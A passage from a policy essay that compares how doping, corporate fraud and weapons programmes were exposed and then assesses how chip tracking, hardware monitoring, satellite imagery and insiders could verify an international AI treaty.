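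The known cases may also be the ones that were easier to find. All the diversion schemes Epoch AI lists used middlemen, who have to advertise, take payments and forge paperwork. Reporters could find Chinese sellers because selling these chips is legal inside China. A government that bought chips through its own front companies and never resold them would leave fewer traces for anyone tracking chips under a treaty.

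Finding the smugglers has not usually meant recovering the chips. American prosecutors say at least $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025, ten months before the indictment was unsealed.

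## What the cases have in common, and how typical they are

The first leads in the biggest chip-smuggling cases are still secret, but we know who pointed to the violator in most of the older cases, so we can compare those. The table leaves out the Chinese swimmers, because no authority found that they had broken the rules, and Curveball's mobile laboratories, because they did not exist. We count the delay from the earliest known warning, or from the start of inspections if there was no warning, to an official finding or an admission.

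| Case | First lead | Proof | Legal power | What technical tests contributed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festina, 1998 | Customs search, possibly after a tip | Drugs, a team document, confessions | Customs and police searches, custody | Race tests all negative; hospital samples confirmed EPO | Days after the search, but nearly five years after officials described the EPO problem |
| BALCO, 2003 | A coach's syringe | Retested urine, testimony, guilty pleas | Federal search warrants and subpoenas | Missed THG until the syringe arrived, then caught several users | Months for THG users, four years for Marion Jones |
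| Armstrong, 2012 | Former teammate and an acquaintance of the team | 26 sworn witnesses, payments, blood values | None of USADA's own, but federal subpoenas and Italian police helped | About 200 tests without a sanction; caught two later witnesses | Eight years after insiders' accounts became public |
| Russia, 2015–16 | Married couple, through a broadcaster | Recordings, scratched bottles, salt, a leaked database | None inside Russia | Found the drugs, but officials hid the results | More than five years |
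| Theranos, 2016 | Employees | The company's own quality control records | Regulator's right to enter a certified laboratory | Machines failed their checks and staff left data out | 26 months |
| Luckin, 2020 | Investigators filming in shops | Internal investigation by the board | None for the lead | None known | Two months |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Exhaust measurement on the road | Road and laboratory results, engineers' admission | Power to refuse approval of new cars | Official test fooled, road test decisive | 16 months |
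| Iraq, nuclear, 1991 | Inspectors' observations and a defector | Photographs, dust, seized documents | UN resolution after a lost war | Earlier inspections missed it; dust samples confirmed it | Two months |
| Iraq, biological, 1995 | Foreign sellers' records | Iraq's admissions, hidden documents | The same resolution, plus sanctions | Little | Four years |
| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium and waste samples | The same samples | Special inspection, which North Korea refused | Lead and proof of a false declaration, but not its size | Two months |
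| Iran, 2003 | Intelligence, made public by an exile group | Site visits, swipe samples, admissions | Negotiated access | Forced Iran to drop two false claims | 14 months |
| Supermicro, 2026 (alleged) | Not public | Messages, payments, camera footage | American criminal investigation | None known | Unknown |

### What recurs, and two exceptions

Insiders gave the first lead in four of the twelve cases: BALCO, Armstrong, Russia and Theranos. In Iraq in 1991, credit goes to both an engineer who had fled the country and the inspectors who noticed Tarmiya's electricity supply. Outside investigators opened four more cases. Customs officers, people filming in coffee shops, readers of sales records and intelligence agencies opened one each. A technical test came first only at Volkswagen and in North Korea.

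The person who gave the lead seldom supplied all the proof. Usually somebody later found an object or document that supported their account, such as a scratched bottle cap or a page of failed quality checks. Armstrong's case relied more on testimony than most, but USADA had so many witnesses that the reliability of any one of them mattered less.

Several of these insiders got nowhere at first. Vitaly Stepanov told WADA officials about Russia in 2010, Erika Cheung complained to her managers in 2013, and Betsy Andreu's account of the hospital conversation was public for eight years before Armstrong lost his titles. They had told people who were part of the scheme, who had no power to check, or who stood to lose if the story was true. We remember the ignored insiders who turned out to be right, but officials must also have dropped many false accusations that nobody wrote about. Curveball's false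 account is in the record only because officials believed him and went to war. These cases therefore don't show that officials should believe insiders more readily.

The cases support checking an insider's story quickly when it leads to a testable prediction. WADA could have moved Russian samples to a foreign laboratory in 2010 without first deciding whether Stepanov was honest, just as the BALCO syringe could be tested without judging its sender.

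In the two exceptions, testers compared two measurements that should have agreed. At Volkswagen they compared exhaust on the road with exhaust on rollers, and in North Korea they compared plutonium with the waste from making it. The cheats had prepared for one measurement but not for the comparison. With Iraq's growth medium, Luckin's receipts and Megaspeed's missing chips, people compared counts and records instead of physical samples, and none of the comparisons in these five cases needed an insider.

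All twelve cases are here because they are well known, though, and that is a poor way to draw a sample.

### Violations with and without a positive test

Sport is the best place to look for a fuller count, because WADA has recorded every doping violation reported to it since 2013. WADA counted 1,640 violations from positive tests and 283 without one in 2018, and 1,537 and 377 in 2019. For 2020, WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violation (ADRV) Report* (2023) gives 672 and 263. The share of violations without a positive test therefore rose from 15% in 2018 to 20% in 2019 and 28% in 2020.

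Most of the 2020 rise in the share of violations established without a positive test was probably due to the pandemic. Testers collected 46% fewer samples than in 2019, and violations from positive tests fell by 56%, while other violations fell by only 30%. Investigators could still read documents during lockdowns, and WADA counts these other violations by the year of the decision, so the 2020 figure includes inquiries that began earlier.

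In its press summaries, WADA attributes all the violations without a positive test to "evidence-based intelligence". This gives investigators too much credit, because some of these violations came from the testing programme. The breakdown by type in the 2019 report includes 106 cases in which athletes refused, evaded or failed to give a sample, and an athlete can only refuse a test if a tester asks for a sample. Another 23 athletes broke the whereabouts rules, usually by missing tests or failing to say where testers could find them three times within a year. Fourteen violations came directly from the values in athletes' biological passports.

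These add up to 143 cases that testing produced without a positive sample, out of 351 athletes in this category. The true number of athletes may be slightly lower, because one athlete can appear under several types. Together with the positives, these cases mean that testing accounts for up to 89% of athletes' violations in 2019. For 2020, the figures are 112 of 238 athletes and up to 86% of all athletes' violations.

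A fair count would also move some cases from tests to insiders and investigators. The Star's *Four Per Cent Increase* (2024) reports that testers at the Paris Olympics used a risk assessment to choose which athletes to target in the vast majority of their tests. WADA doesn't publish how often a tip led to a positive test, so 89% is an upper limit on the share of cases that tests caught unaided.

The later reports look similar as far as one can tell. SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* gives 2,301 positive tests and 2,005 sanctions for 2023. It separates violations found through positive tests from those based on other evidence only for the ten countries with the most violations. These countries had 751 violations from positive tests and 188 from other evidence, or 20%. Russia had 100 of the 188, mostly for doping between 2011 and 2015 that the Moscow laboratory's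 data exposed. Without Russia, the share from other evidence falls to 12%.

So one insider's database, and years of work on it, noticeably changed the world totals. The other big contributor was Italy, where doping is a crime and the police investigate it. Of Italy's 109 violations, 46 came from evidence other than a positive test, compared with 5 of India's 222. Countries that give investigators powers and work to do seem to get cases from them. This is also a reason for caution about the 89%. Anti-doping organisations collected 278,047 samples in 2019, while for years WADA employed a single investigator. An organisation that spends nearly all its effort on testing will get most of its cases from testing, whether or not that is the best use of the money.

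### How many dopers the tests miss

About 1% of samples tested positive in 2019. The rate has been a little lower since: 0.65% in 2021 and 0.77% in 2022, according to WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures*, and 0.80% in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. (WADA also changed which samples it counts, so the early and late figures don't match exactly.)

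The share of samples that test positive is lower than the share of athletes who do, because many athletes give more than one sample. The ITA took more than 44,400 samples from about 17,200 athletes in 2024, or about 2.6 each. If 1% of samples are positive and every positive comes from a different person, about 2.6% of athletes test positive in a year.

Surveys give much higher figures for doping. In the best known, Ulrich and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Athletics Championships had doped. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives their estimate for the other event, the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, as 57.1%. Official tests there were positive in 3.6% of cases.

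Athletes have a reason to lie to a survey about doping, so the researchers used a method that makes it impossible to tell who has confessed. Each athlete answers one of two questions, depending on a random fact that only the athlete knows, such as the date of a relative's birthday. One question asks about doping, and the other is harmless, for instance whether the birthday falls in the first half of the year. The researchers see only "yes" or "no", not which question it answers.

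They can still work out how many athletes doped overall. Suppose that, based on their birthdays, two-thirds of athletes get the doping question and one-third get the harmless one, to which half will truthfully say yes. The harmless question should then produce about 17 yeses for every 100 athletes. If 46 in 100 say yes, the other 29 must come from the 67 who got the doping question, so about 44% of athletes doped.

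The estimate depends on athletes following the instructions. If only 10% had doped, 23% of all answers should be yes, given the same birthdays. But if 32% of athletes ignored the instructions and ticked a box at random, 32% of answers would be yes and the estimated doping rate would be 23%, more than double the true rate. If the same 32% ticked "no" to be safe, the estimate would drop to about zero. Researchers cannot tell from the total alone whether careless or frightened answers have distorted it.

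The 32% was chosen for a reason. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey given at the same two events. Each athlete read five statements and reported only how many were true. Four were about birthdays, each with an even chance of being true, and the fifth was that the athlete had deliberately broken the doping rules in the previous year by taking a banned drug or using a banned method. On average two of the four birthday statements are true, so an average answer of 2.2 would mean that about 20% of athletes had doped.

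This method gave 21.2% at the World Championships, about half the earlier figure, and 10.6% in Doha, less than a fifth of the earlier figure there. The margins of error are wide, about 10% to 33% for the World Championships and 2% to 19% for Doha. The researchers also estimated that 31.9% of the athletes at the World Championships had not followed the instructions.

The same athletes answered both surveys at the World Championships, so the difference can't come from asking different people. Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher figure must be closer to the truth just because people under-report embarrassing things. They also cite a study by James and colleagues that used both methods on one group. The two methods agreed on hormone-boosting dietary supplements, at about 60%, but for doping the two-question method gave 55.4% and the counting method 12.8%.

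Random ticking could explain this pattern, because it pulls the two-question estimate towards 50% and so would change a true figure of 10% much more than one of 60%. Another possible explanation is that athletes are willing to admit to taking supplements, but dopers who are counting true statements leave out the one about doping. I don't think these data can show which explanation is right. *Hidden figures*, written by members of WADA's own working group on doping prevalence, acknowledges this. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) continue the argument for the other side in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, which compares the two methods on the same question.

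Most other indirect surveys of elite athletes give between 0 and 25%, and the pooled estimate of Sagoe and colleagues was 8.7% to 15.5%. With that range and the 2.6% from above, testing in a given year catches somewhere between a sixth and a third of the athletes who dope. This estimate is very rough because the surveys and the tests cover different athletes, national agencies test many of the same people as the ITA, and some positives come from contamination. However, the conclusion that testing misses most athletes who dope does not depend on the 43.6%. Even at the bottom of the second survey's margin of error, about 10% of the athletes at the World Championships had doped in the past year, while 0.5% of the tests there were positive.

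### Who finds fraud

Fraud has no equivalent of WADA, so the statistics come from surveys and collections of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its 2026 survey covers 2,402 cases, and tips uncovered 43% of them. Tips had the same share in the 2024 edition, where more than half of them came from employees, and external auditors found only 3% of the frauds.

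The association asks examiners to describe a fraud they have investigated, where the investigation is over and they are reasonably sure who did it. This excludes frauds that nobody noticed, and usually those handled without an examiner, such as an invoice that the accounting software rejected or a small theft that a manager dealt with. The survey is good evidence that a tip is the most likely reason a fraud gets investigated, but it doesn't measure how much fraud routine controls stop.

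The standard study of corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Employees brought 17% to light, the media 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets, such as those for health care or energy, 13%. Auditors found 10%, less than any of these groups, although checking the accounts was their job. The Securities and Exchange Commission found 7%.

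This matches the Theranos case well enough. But the researchers found their cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits, and shareholders sue when bad news has already hurt the share price. If an auditor refuses to sign false accounts and the company corrects them before publication, there is no bad news and no lawsuit, so the auditor's success never enters the data.

The same three economists later estimated how much fraud stays hidden, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the scandal at the energy company Enron, all its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old books. The economists compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The shares in the earlier study therefore describe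 that detected third. The comparison also suggests that auditors can find a good deal more when they have a reason to look, as the inspectors at Theranos did after Cheung's complaint.

Payment card fraud is different because software detects much of it. Banks' systems score each payment as it happens by comparing it with the customer's usual spending and known patterns of theft, then block or query suspicious ones. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported that its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while £722 million got through. By that count, the banks stopped about two-thirds of it. The figures cover online banking and cheques as well as cards, and the banks do their own counting, so some of the "prevented" fraud may have been legitimate payments.

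Card fraud suits automated detection because victims read their statements and complain. Within weeks the bank learns which frauds its software missed, and it can correct the software with thousands of new examples. Doping and secret weapons programmes lack victims who report them in this way. Athletes usually can't tell when a rival has cheated them by doping, so testers get little feedback on what they are missing. WADA learned about the mistakes in its Russian data years late, from an informant.

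### Why famous cases make tests look bad

In an invented example, 1,000 athletes start doping in the same year. Tests catch 300 of them within two years. Of the 700 who carry on, insiders and investigators expose 70 after about a decade, and the 10 most successful of those become famous cases.

How important tests appear depends on which cases are counted. Tests caught none of the famous ten, but they account for 81% of the 370 violations in the official statistics. If we could see every doper, we would find that tests caught 30%, people caught 7%, and the other 63% were never caught.

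If the tests had caught only 3 of the 1,000, the ten famous cases would look the same. We can't tell from a list of scandals how well the tests work, because a doper has to get past them for years to become the subject of a scandal. Armstrong's doping would not have prompted a federal investigation if a laboratory had caught him in his first season.

The Paris Olympics are an example. In the six months before the Games, the ITA's programme tested nearly 90% of the participating athletes at least once. According to The Star, the agency reported five violations from the 6,130 samples it collected at the Games, and more than 40 others, apparently from the earlier testing. Someone who heard only about the five cases would think that testing had found almost nothing, because most of the athletes it had caught weren't at the Games.

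The same filter probably makes the delays of five or eight years in the table longer than usual, because long-running schemes have more time to grow large and become famous. Famous cheats also tend to have had money, doctors, lawyers or a government behind them, and were harder to catch than the average cheat. Some ordinary athletes dope crudely and are caught by simple testing. In 2019, according to WADA's tables, one in five samples from bodybuilders was positive, compared with about one in 300 from footballers. Three-quarters of all positives that year came from samples taken at competitions, whose dates athletes know in advance.

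### Cheats who never start

Deterred cheats are an even bigger gap in the record, because they leave no trace. Sports officials regularly claim that testing deters. When WADA published its figures for 2018, its director general, Olivier Niggli, said that the importance of no-notice testing for "detection and deterrence" was clear. His figures make its importance clear for detection but not for deterrence, because a perfect test that frightened everyone out of doping would produce no positives, and neither would a test that never worked.

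Countries' rates of positive tests are hard to interpret. National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report* (2025) gives the 2024 rate as 3.6% of samples in India, 1.1% in the United States, 0.7% in Russia and 0.2% in China. India's anti-doping agency attributed its high rate to more intensive efforts to catch dopers. That may be the reason, or India may have more doping, or its athletes may be worse at hiding it. China's low rate could mean clean athletes, successful deterrence, skilful doping or a lenient agency. Russia's official rate would have looked reassuring while the Moscow laboratory was reporting positives as negative.

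A better approach is to compare how many athletes dope under heavy and light testing. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* comes closest to this. The survey found that doping was no more common in the sports that USADA considers high-risk than in the others. Athletes in the highest risk group typically give the most samples and must name an hour every day when testers can find them. If testing made no difference, high-risk sports should have more doping, so the researchers suggest that heavier testing may have deterred some athletes. But USADA's risk categories may be poor measures of the temptation to dope, or the athletes who face the most testing may be the most careful about what they admit, even in a survey.

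The pandemic might have offered another comparison, since testing nearly halved in 2020. SwimSwam suggests that testers may have missed doping in those years. But nobody seems to have run comparable prevalence surveys before and after, and the mix of athletes tested changed as well as the number. Sport has been slow to measure how common doping is. WADA set up a working group on prevalence in 2011, and the results of that year's surveys stayed under embargo until 2016, although some leaked. Petróczi and colleagues write that the delay interrupted the group's work until 2017.

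I find the cheats' behaviour better evidence that tests matter than any of these statistics. Armstrong's team flew to Valencia to have blood drawn because a new EPO test was coming. Russia's security service spent months learning to open a bottle cap, Volkswagen wrote software that recognised a test, and the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers. People would not go to this trouble if the tests posed no threat. The tests did not stop them, but made cheating too expensive for athletes without a private doctor or a ministry to do it this way. Some of those athletes will have doped anyway and appeared among the 1,537. Others presumably decided not to dope, though nobody can say how many.

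If testing removes careless cheats and deters those with little money, the cheats who remain will be mostly skilled and well funded, and tests are worst at catching them. Insiders then look indispensable in the table partly because testing has already removed or deterred the easier cases.

### Which claims survive

The famous cases, even if few and unusual, are enough to show that someone who knows how the tests work can cheat and still pass a long run of them. The prevalence surveys support this for ordinary athletes too. Once a scheme has beaten the tests, its exposure usually seems to depend on an insider, an outside investigator or a new kind of measurement. But this pattern comes only from schemes that were exposed. In the fraud research, about two-thirds of schemes never came to light, and the proportion in sport may be even higher.

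Instruments catch cheats in both doping and card payments. Testing produced at least three-quarters of recorded doping violations in each year from 2018 to 2020, counting refusals and missed tests. The stronger claim, that people catch cheats and instruments don't, holds up better for fraud inside companies. There, tips and outsiders exposed more frauds than auditors did in both sets of data, though both leave out frauds that controls stopped early.

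Neither the cases nor the statistics show how often insiders are right. Finding out would require following every tip that an agency received, including the false ones, to the end. The agencies in these cases have published how many reports they receive, but not how many turned out to be true.

All of these statistics are about athletes, employees and companies, which are numerous and usually subject to a police force they don't control. There is no comparable count for governments. Four countries in the table cheated as states, and even with every other known case added, there would be too few for percentages to mean much. The famous cases are nearly all the evidence there is about governments, so nobody can correct the sample by looking up obscure ones.

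## What technical monitoring could see under an AI treaty

Because there are so few cases of governments caught cheating, the designers of an AI treaty also have to use engineering to work out what instruments could detect. Nobody has yet used these instruments to enforce a treaty, so the evidence consists of designs, security researchers' attacks on similar devices, and attempts to find data centres from the outside.

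Baker and colleagues want inspectors at declared sites to confirm that the declared computing produced the models and outputs the government says it did, that those models obey the treaty's rules, and that the sites did no other large-scale work. Inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared sites. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If they had a 90% chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a secret site, it would build the secret site.

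### Checking declared computing

A full declaration would include a company's most valuable secrets, such as its training code and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing declarations on small "trusted clusters" of computers, which the inspectors would supply and guard. The inspected side would control everything that left the building, which would be little more than a verdict on compliance.

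Inspectors could check the declarations against records kept by the chips themselves. Many chips already have secure boot, which blocks system software that an authority has not approved. Approved software could record what a chip computes and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip. Inspectors would then have a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. The software could also slow a chip down unless it regularly received a new licence, so a chip that went missing from its declared site would soon be of little use.

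Parts of such monitoring already exist. Developers have published a limited version of the certificates, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing of AI models with Anthropic and OpenMined. But under a treaty, the chips would sit in buildings controlled by a government that might want to break their security, as Russia did with the supposedly tamper-evident caps on its athletes' urine bottles. Individual researchers on small budgets have defeated the security features of several leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

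Inspectors could avoid trusting the chips by attaching their own network taps. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and a tap would copy a random sample of this traffic for inspectors to compare with what the declared work should produce. But to capture everything that passes between chips, engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers package with the chips. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but pick up less.

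Inspectors could also measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They would compare how much computing the sensors suggest the chips did with how much the declared work needed. If the chips used far more power than the work required, they were probably doing something else as well. Inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen stretches of a declared training run to see whether they got roughly the same results. Both methods need a precise claim to check, as did the comparisons that exposed Volkswagen and North Korea.

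A cheat might be able to fake a training record that survives such a check, and researchers lack complete methods for converting power readings into amounts of computing. Measurement error also leaves room to cheat. If inspectors could account for a site's computing to within 5% (an invented figure), a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues accept some error because they want to police only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

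Their list of unsolved problems covers all three approaches. In July 2025, nobody had a proven way to check a finished chip against its design, to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, or to recognise a faked training record. Engineers still had to find or design suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and might then have to install millions of them. Most of these problems had received little or no research. Computer security specialists usually assume that they can trust the chip's designer, manufacturer or operator, but under a treaty all three might collude against the inspectors.

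Funding for research on devices that attach to chips was small. One funder granted $4.1 million in 2024, and another announced $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Baker and colleagues want skilled attackers, possibly from intelligence agencies, to try to break the devices before mass production.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a cruder check that needs none of this equipment. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can require the owner to switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier, because an idle data centre uses very little power. But governments will want to keep using most of their chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would preserve access to current AI applications, so many chips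 would stay on and inspectors would still need the more precise instruments.

### Counting chips

Inspectors looking for AI chips themselves have two advantages over doping testers. A chip stays where it is until someone moves it, so inspectors who miss it in March can still find it in September, whereas an athlete's body gets rid of a drug and the evidence with it. Every AI chip also comes from a factory, so inspectors don't have to rule out a natural source, as testers do with EPO, which the body also makes.

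Very few factories make leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that turns them into AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

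Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

Tracking new chips would not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company through public information. (The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI counts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the total.) Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million untraced.

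A million untraced chips is about 5% of the total, but it is still a lot of computing. The largest known AI data centre by capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The figure is a rough judgement rather than a calculation, and it is an upper limit on the size of a secret project, because one government is very unlikely to own all the untraced chips.

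The estimates behind it are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from chip makers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Its estimate for Google's own TPU chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the whole untraced remainder. Inspectors who could read the companies' books would produce much better estimates. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or who uses it, and these figures leave out chips smuggled into China.

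The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, is more optimistic. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that if governments located a very large share of existing chips when a treaty began, cheats could hold back few. Locating 99% of 20.2 million chips would be a remarkable achievement and would still leave about 200,000 unlocated. Most of those would probably belong to companies and universities with no wish to break a treaty, but a government would need only some of them to cheat.

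### Finding data centres from the outside

Inspectors could look for the buildings that house AI chips instead of following the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources had located facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the database behind it, which began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. This growth suggests that the 15% was low mostly because the researchers had only recently started. But they look for the largest sites first and can often use company announcements, so the remaining capacity will be harder to locate.

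Their work also shows how technical and human sources combine. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, which they confirmed by finding buildings in satellite images of the county that resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. In another case the first lead came from the images, when researchers looking for a Meta site noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby.

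Epoch AI recognises a modern AI data centre by three features: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less reliable below that.

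The drop is steep because smaller sites use ordinary equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one. Cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and cooling for 100 looks like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

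The 10-megawatt figure relies on one 2025 study by Joshua Clymer, which tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

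Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample included, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. At the usual 95% confidence level, a program that found ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about one in four, while one that found 100 out of 100 could have a rate of up to about 3%. They also do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. If it did so for one in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. They acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

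Satellite images may show a site without making clear that it is an AI data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other ones, and that some confusion with industrial buildings is likely. Infrared images could help, since a data centre in use tends to stay at a steady temperature. Epoch AI reports that some large data centres of ordinary commercial design have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment.

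Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, but so do many factories, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines that also draw power steadily. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need help from the power company, which might answer to the government they suspect.

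All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government tries hard to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods because a determined government could get around them. Hiding a site might still cause a government other trouble, since it usually adds cost and means more people know about the site.

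### What the inspectors never receive

A doping laboratory can analyse only the samples that reach it. Under a treaty, instruments in declared data centres would have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if hidden sites can't be found, inspectors will monitor only the computing that governments choose to show them. The IAEA's inspectors had this problem at Tuwaitha in Iraq, and so did the first inspectors at Theranos.

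Past chip use, like past doping, can be hard to detect. Chips last for years, but when a training run ends they can start other work, and the finished model is a file that someone can copy and move. Unless a tap, a sensor or the chip itself recorded the run, inspectors who arrive a month later may find only ordinary chips. So a limit on how many chips a country has would be much easier to check than a limit on how it uses them.

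### Smaller projects and research

A detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is useful only while a dangerous project needs more than that. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits. They add that detection becomes harder as better chips fit more computing into a smaller building and new training methods let developers spread the work over several sites.

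Baker and colleagues do not estimate how fast the computing needed for a dangerous project will fall, but the pace matters. Suppose a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. The requirement will drop below 10,000 in a little over three years if it halves every year, or in just over two if it falls by two-thirds every year. Baker and colleagues think no treaty can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely by limiting computing. They see monitoring as a way to keep track of the newest systems while governments prepare defences.

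Limits on research are even harder to monitor than limits on hardware. According to Scher, half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents and only about 10²¹ calculations each. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and would monitor runs above 10²² and groups of 16 or more H100s. So these innovations needed less than half the chips, and about a tenth of the calculations, that would bring a project to the inspectors' attention.

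Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a prohibited experiment if they saw one. A urine test checks for a particular molecule, but an AI experiment breaks a research ban because of the idea it tests, and the chips may do much the same arithmetic as they would for a permitted experiment. Scher thinks software might distinguish training from ordinary use by patterns such as power draw, which would help if a treaty banned all new training. Most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to apply.

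Scher also gives reasons why a ban might be easier to enforce than one would expect from the eight-chip figure. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Inspectors could review the code of every training run at the monitored sites, which would include nearly all the largest ones, and ask about any method that was not known before the treaty. A secret team could then invent a technique but would have trouble using it at scale. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. This guess is least convincing for a government that has ordered its own scientists to continue.

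AI may make the problem worse. For now, a secret project needs both skilled people and chips, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be more effective against them than instruments.

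### How far a treaty could rely on instruments

The best argument for relying mainly on technical monitoring is that it could keep secret projects far smaller than today's largest ones. The largest AI data centres hold between 600,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A government that had to keep a secret project below 10,000 to avoid detection by satellite would have about 1% of that, a ceiling much like cycling's haematocrit limit. If inspectors also registered every new chip at the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as old chips failed.

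Technical tests also work in countries where it is dangerous for insiders to talk, as the plutonium samples did in North Korea. Inspectors can repeat a measurement in front of a sceptical third government, which is harder to do with a secret agent's report.

Most of the instruments for checking declared sites don't exist yet, and none has been tested against an adversary with a state's resources. The governments under inspection would have years to study the devices on their own territory. Clean results from declared sites could give false reassurance, as they did in Iraq before 1991. Sport can tolerate a system that catches a third of dopers or fewer each year because each one does limited harm, but a treaty would need a much higher detection rate if a single secret project could be catastrophic.

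The disagreement depends mainly on how many chips a dangerous project needs. Even a state would struggle to hide a project that needs well over 100,000, and instruments could do most of the monitoring. Instruments would probably miss a project that needs fewer than 10,000 unless somebody told inspectors where to look. Because the number is likely to fall, instruments would be most useful in a treaty's first years. Inspectors would have to start with chip counts, satellite images and proof that idle chips are switched off, because the more precise devices would not be ready.

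## What insiders and intelligence could add under an AI treaty

Satellites would probably miss a secret data centre with a few thousand chips, but the people who built and ran it would know about it. Baker and colleagues propose learning what these people know through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes help staff who want to report a violation. Interviews may also reveal a violation that staff want to hide, because people who have agreed on a lie often tell it inconsistently. Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers.

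Only the intelligence agencies could work without help from the government under suspicion. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because countries would take on new risks if they authorised an international body to spy on them. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. But an agency often can't show its evidence without endangering its source, and other governments may not take its word.

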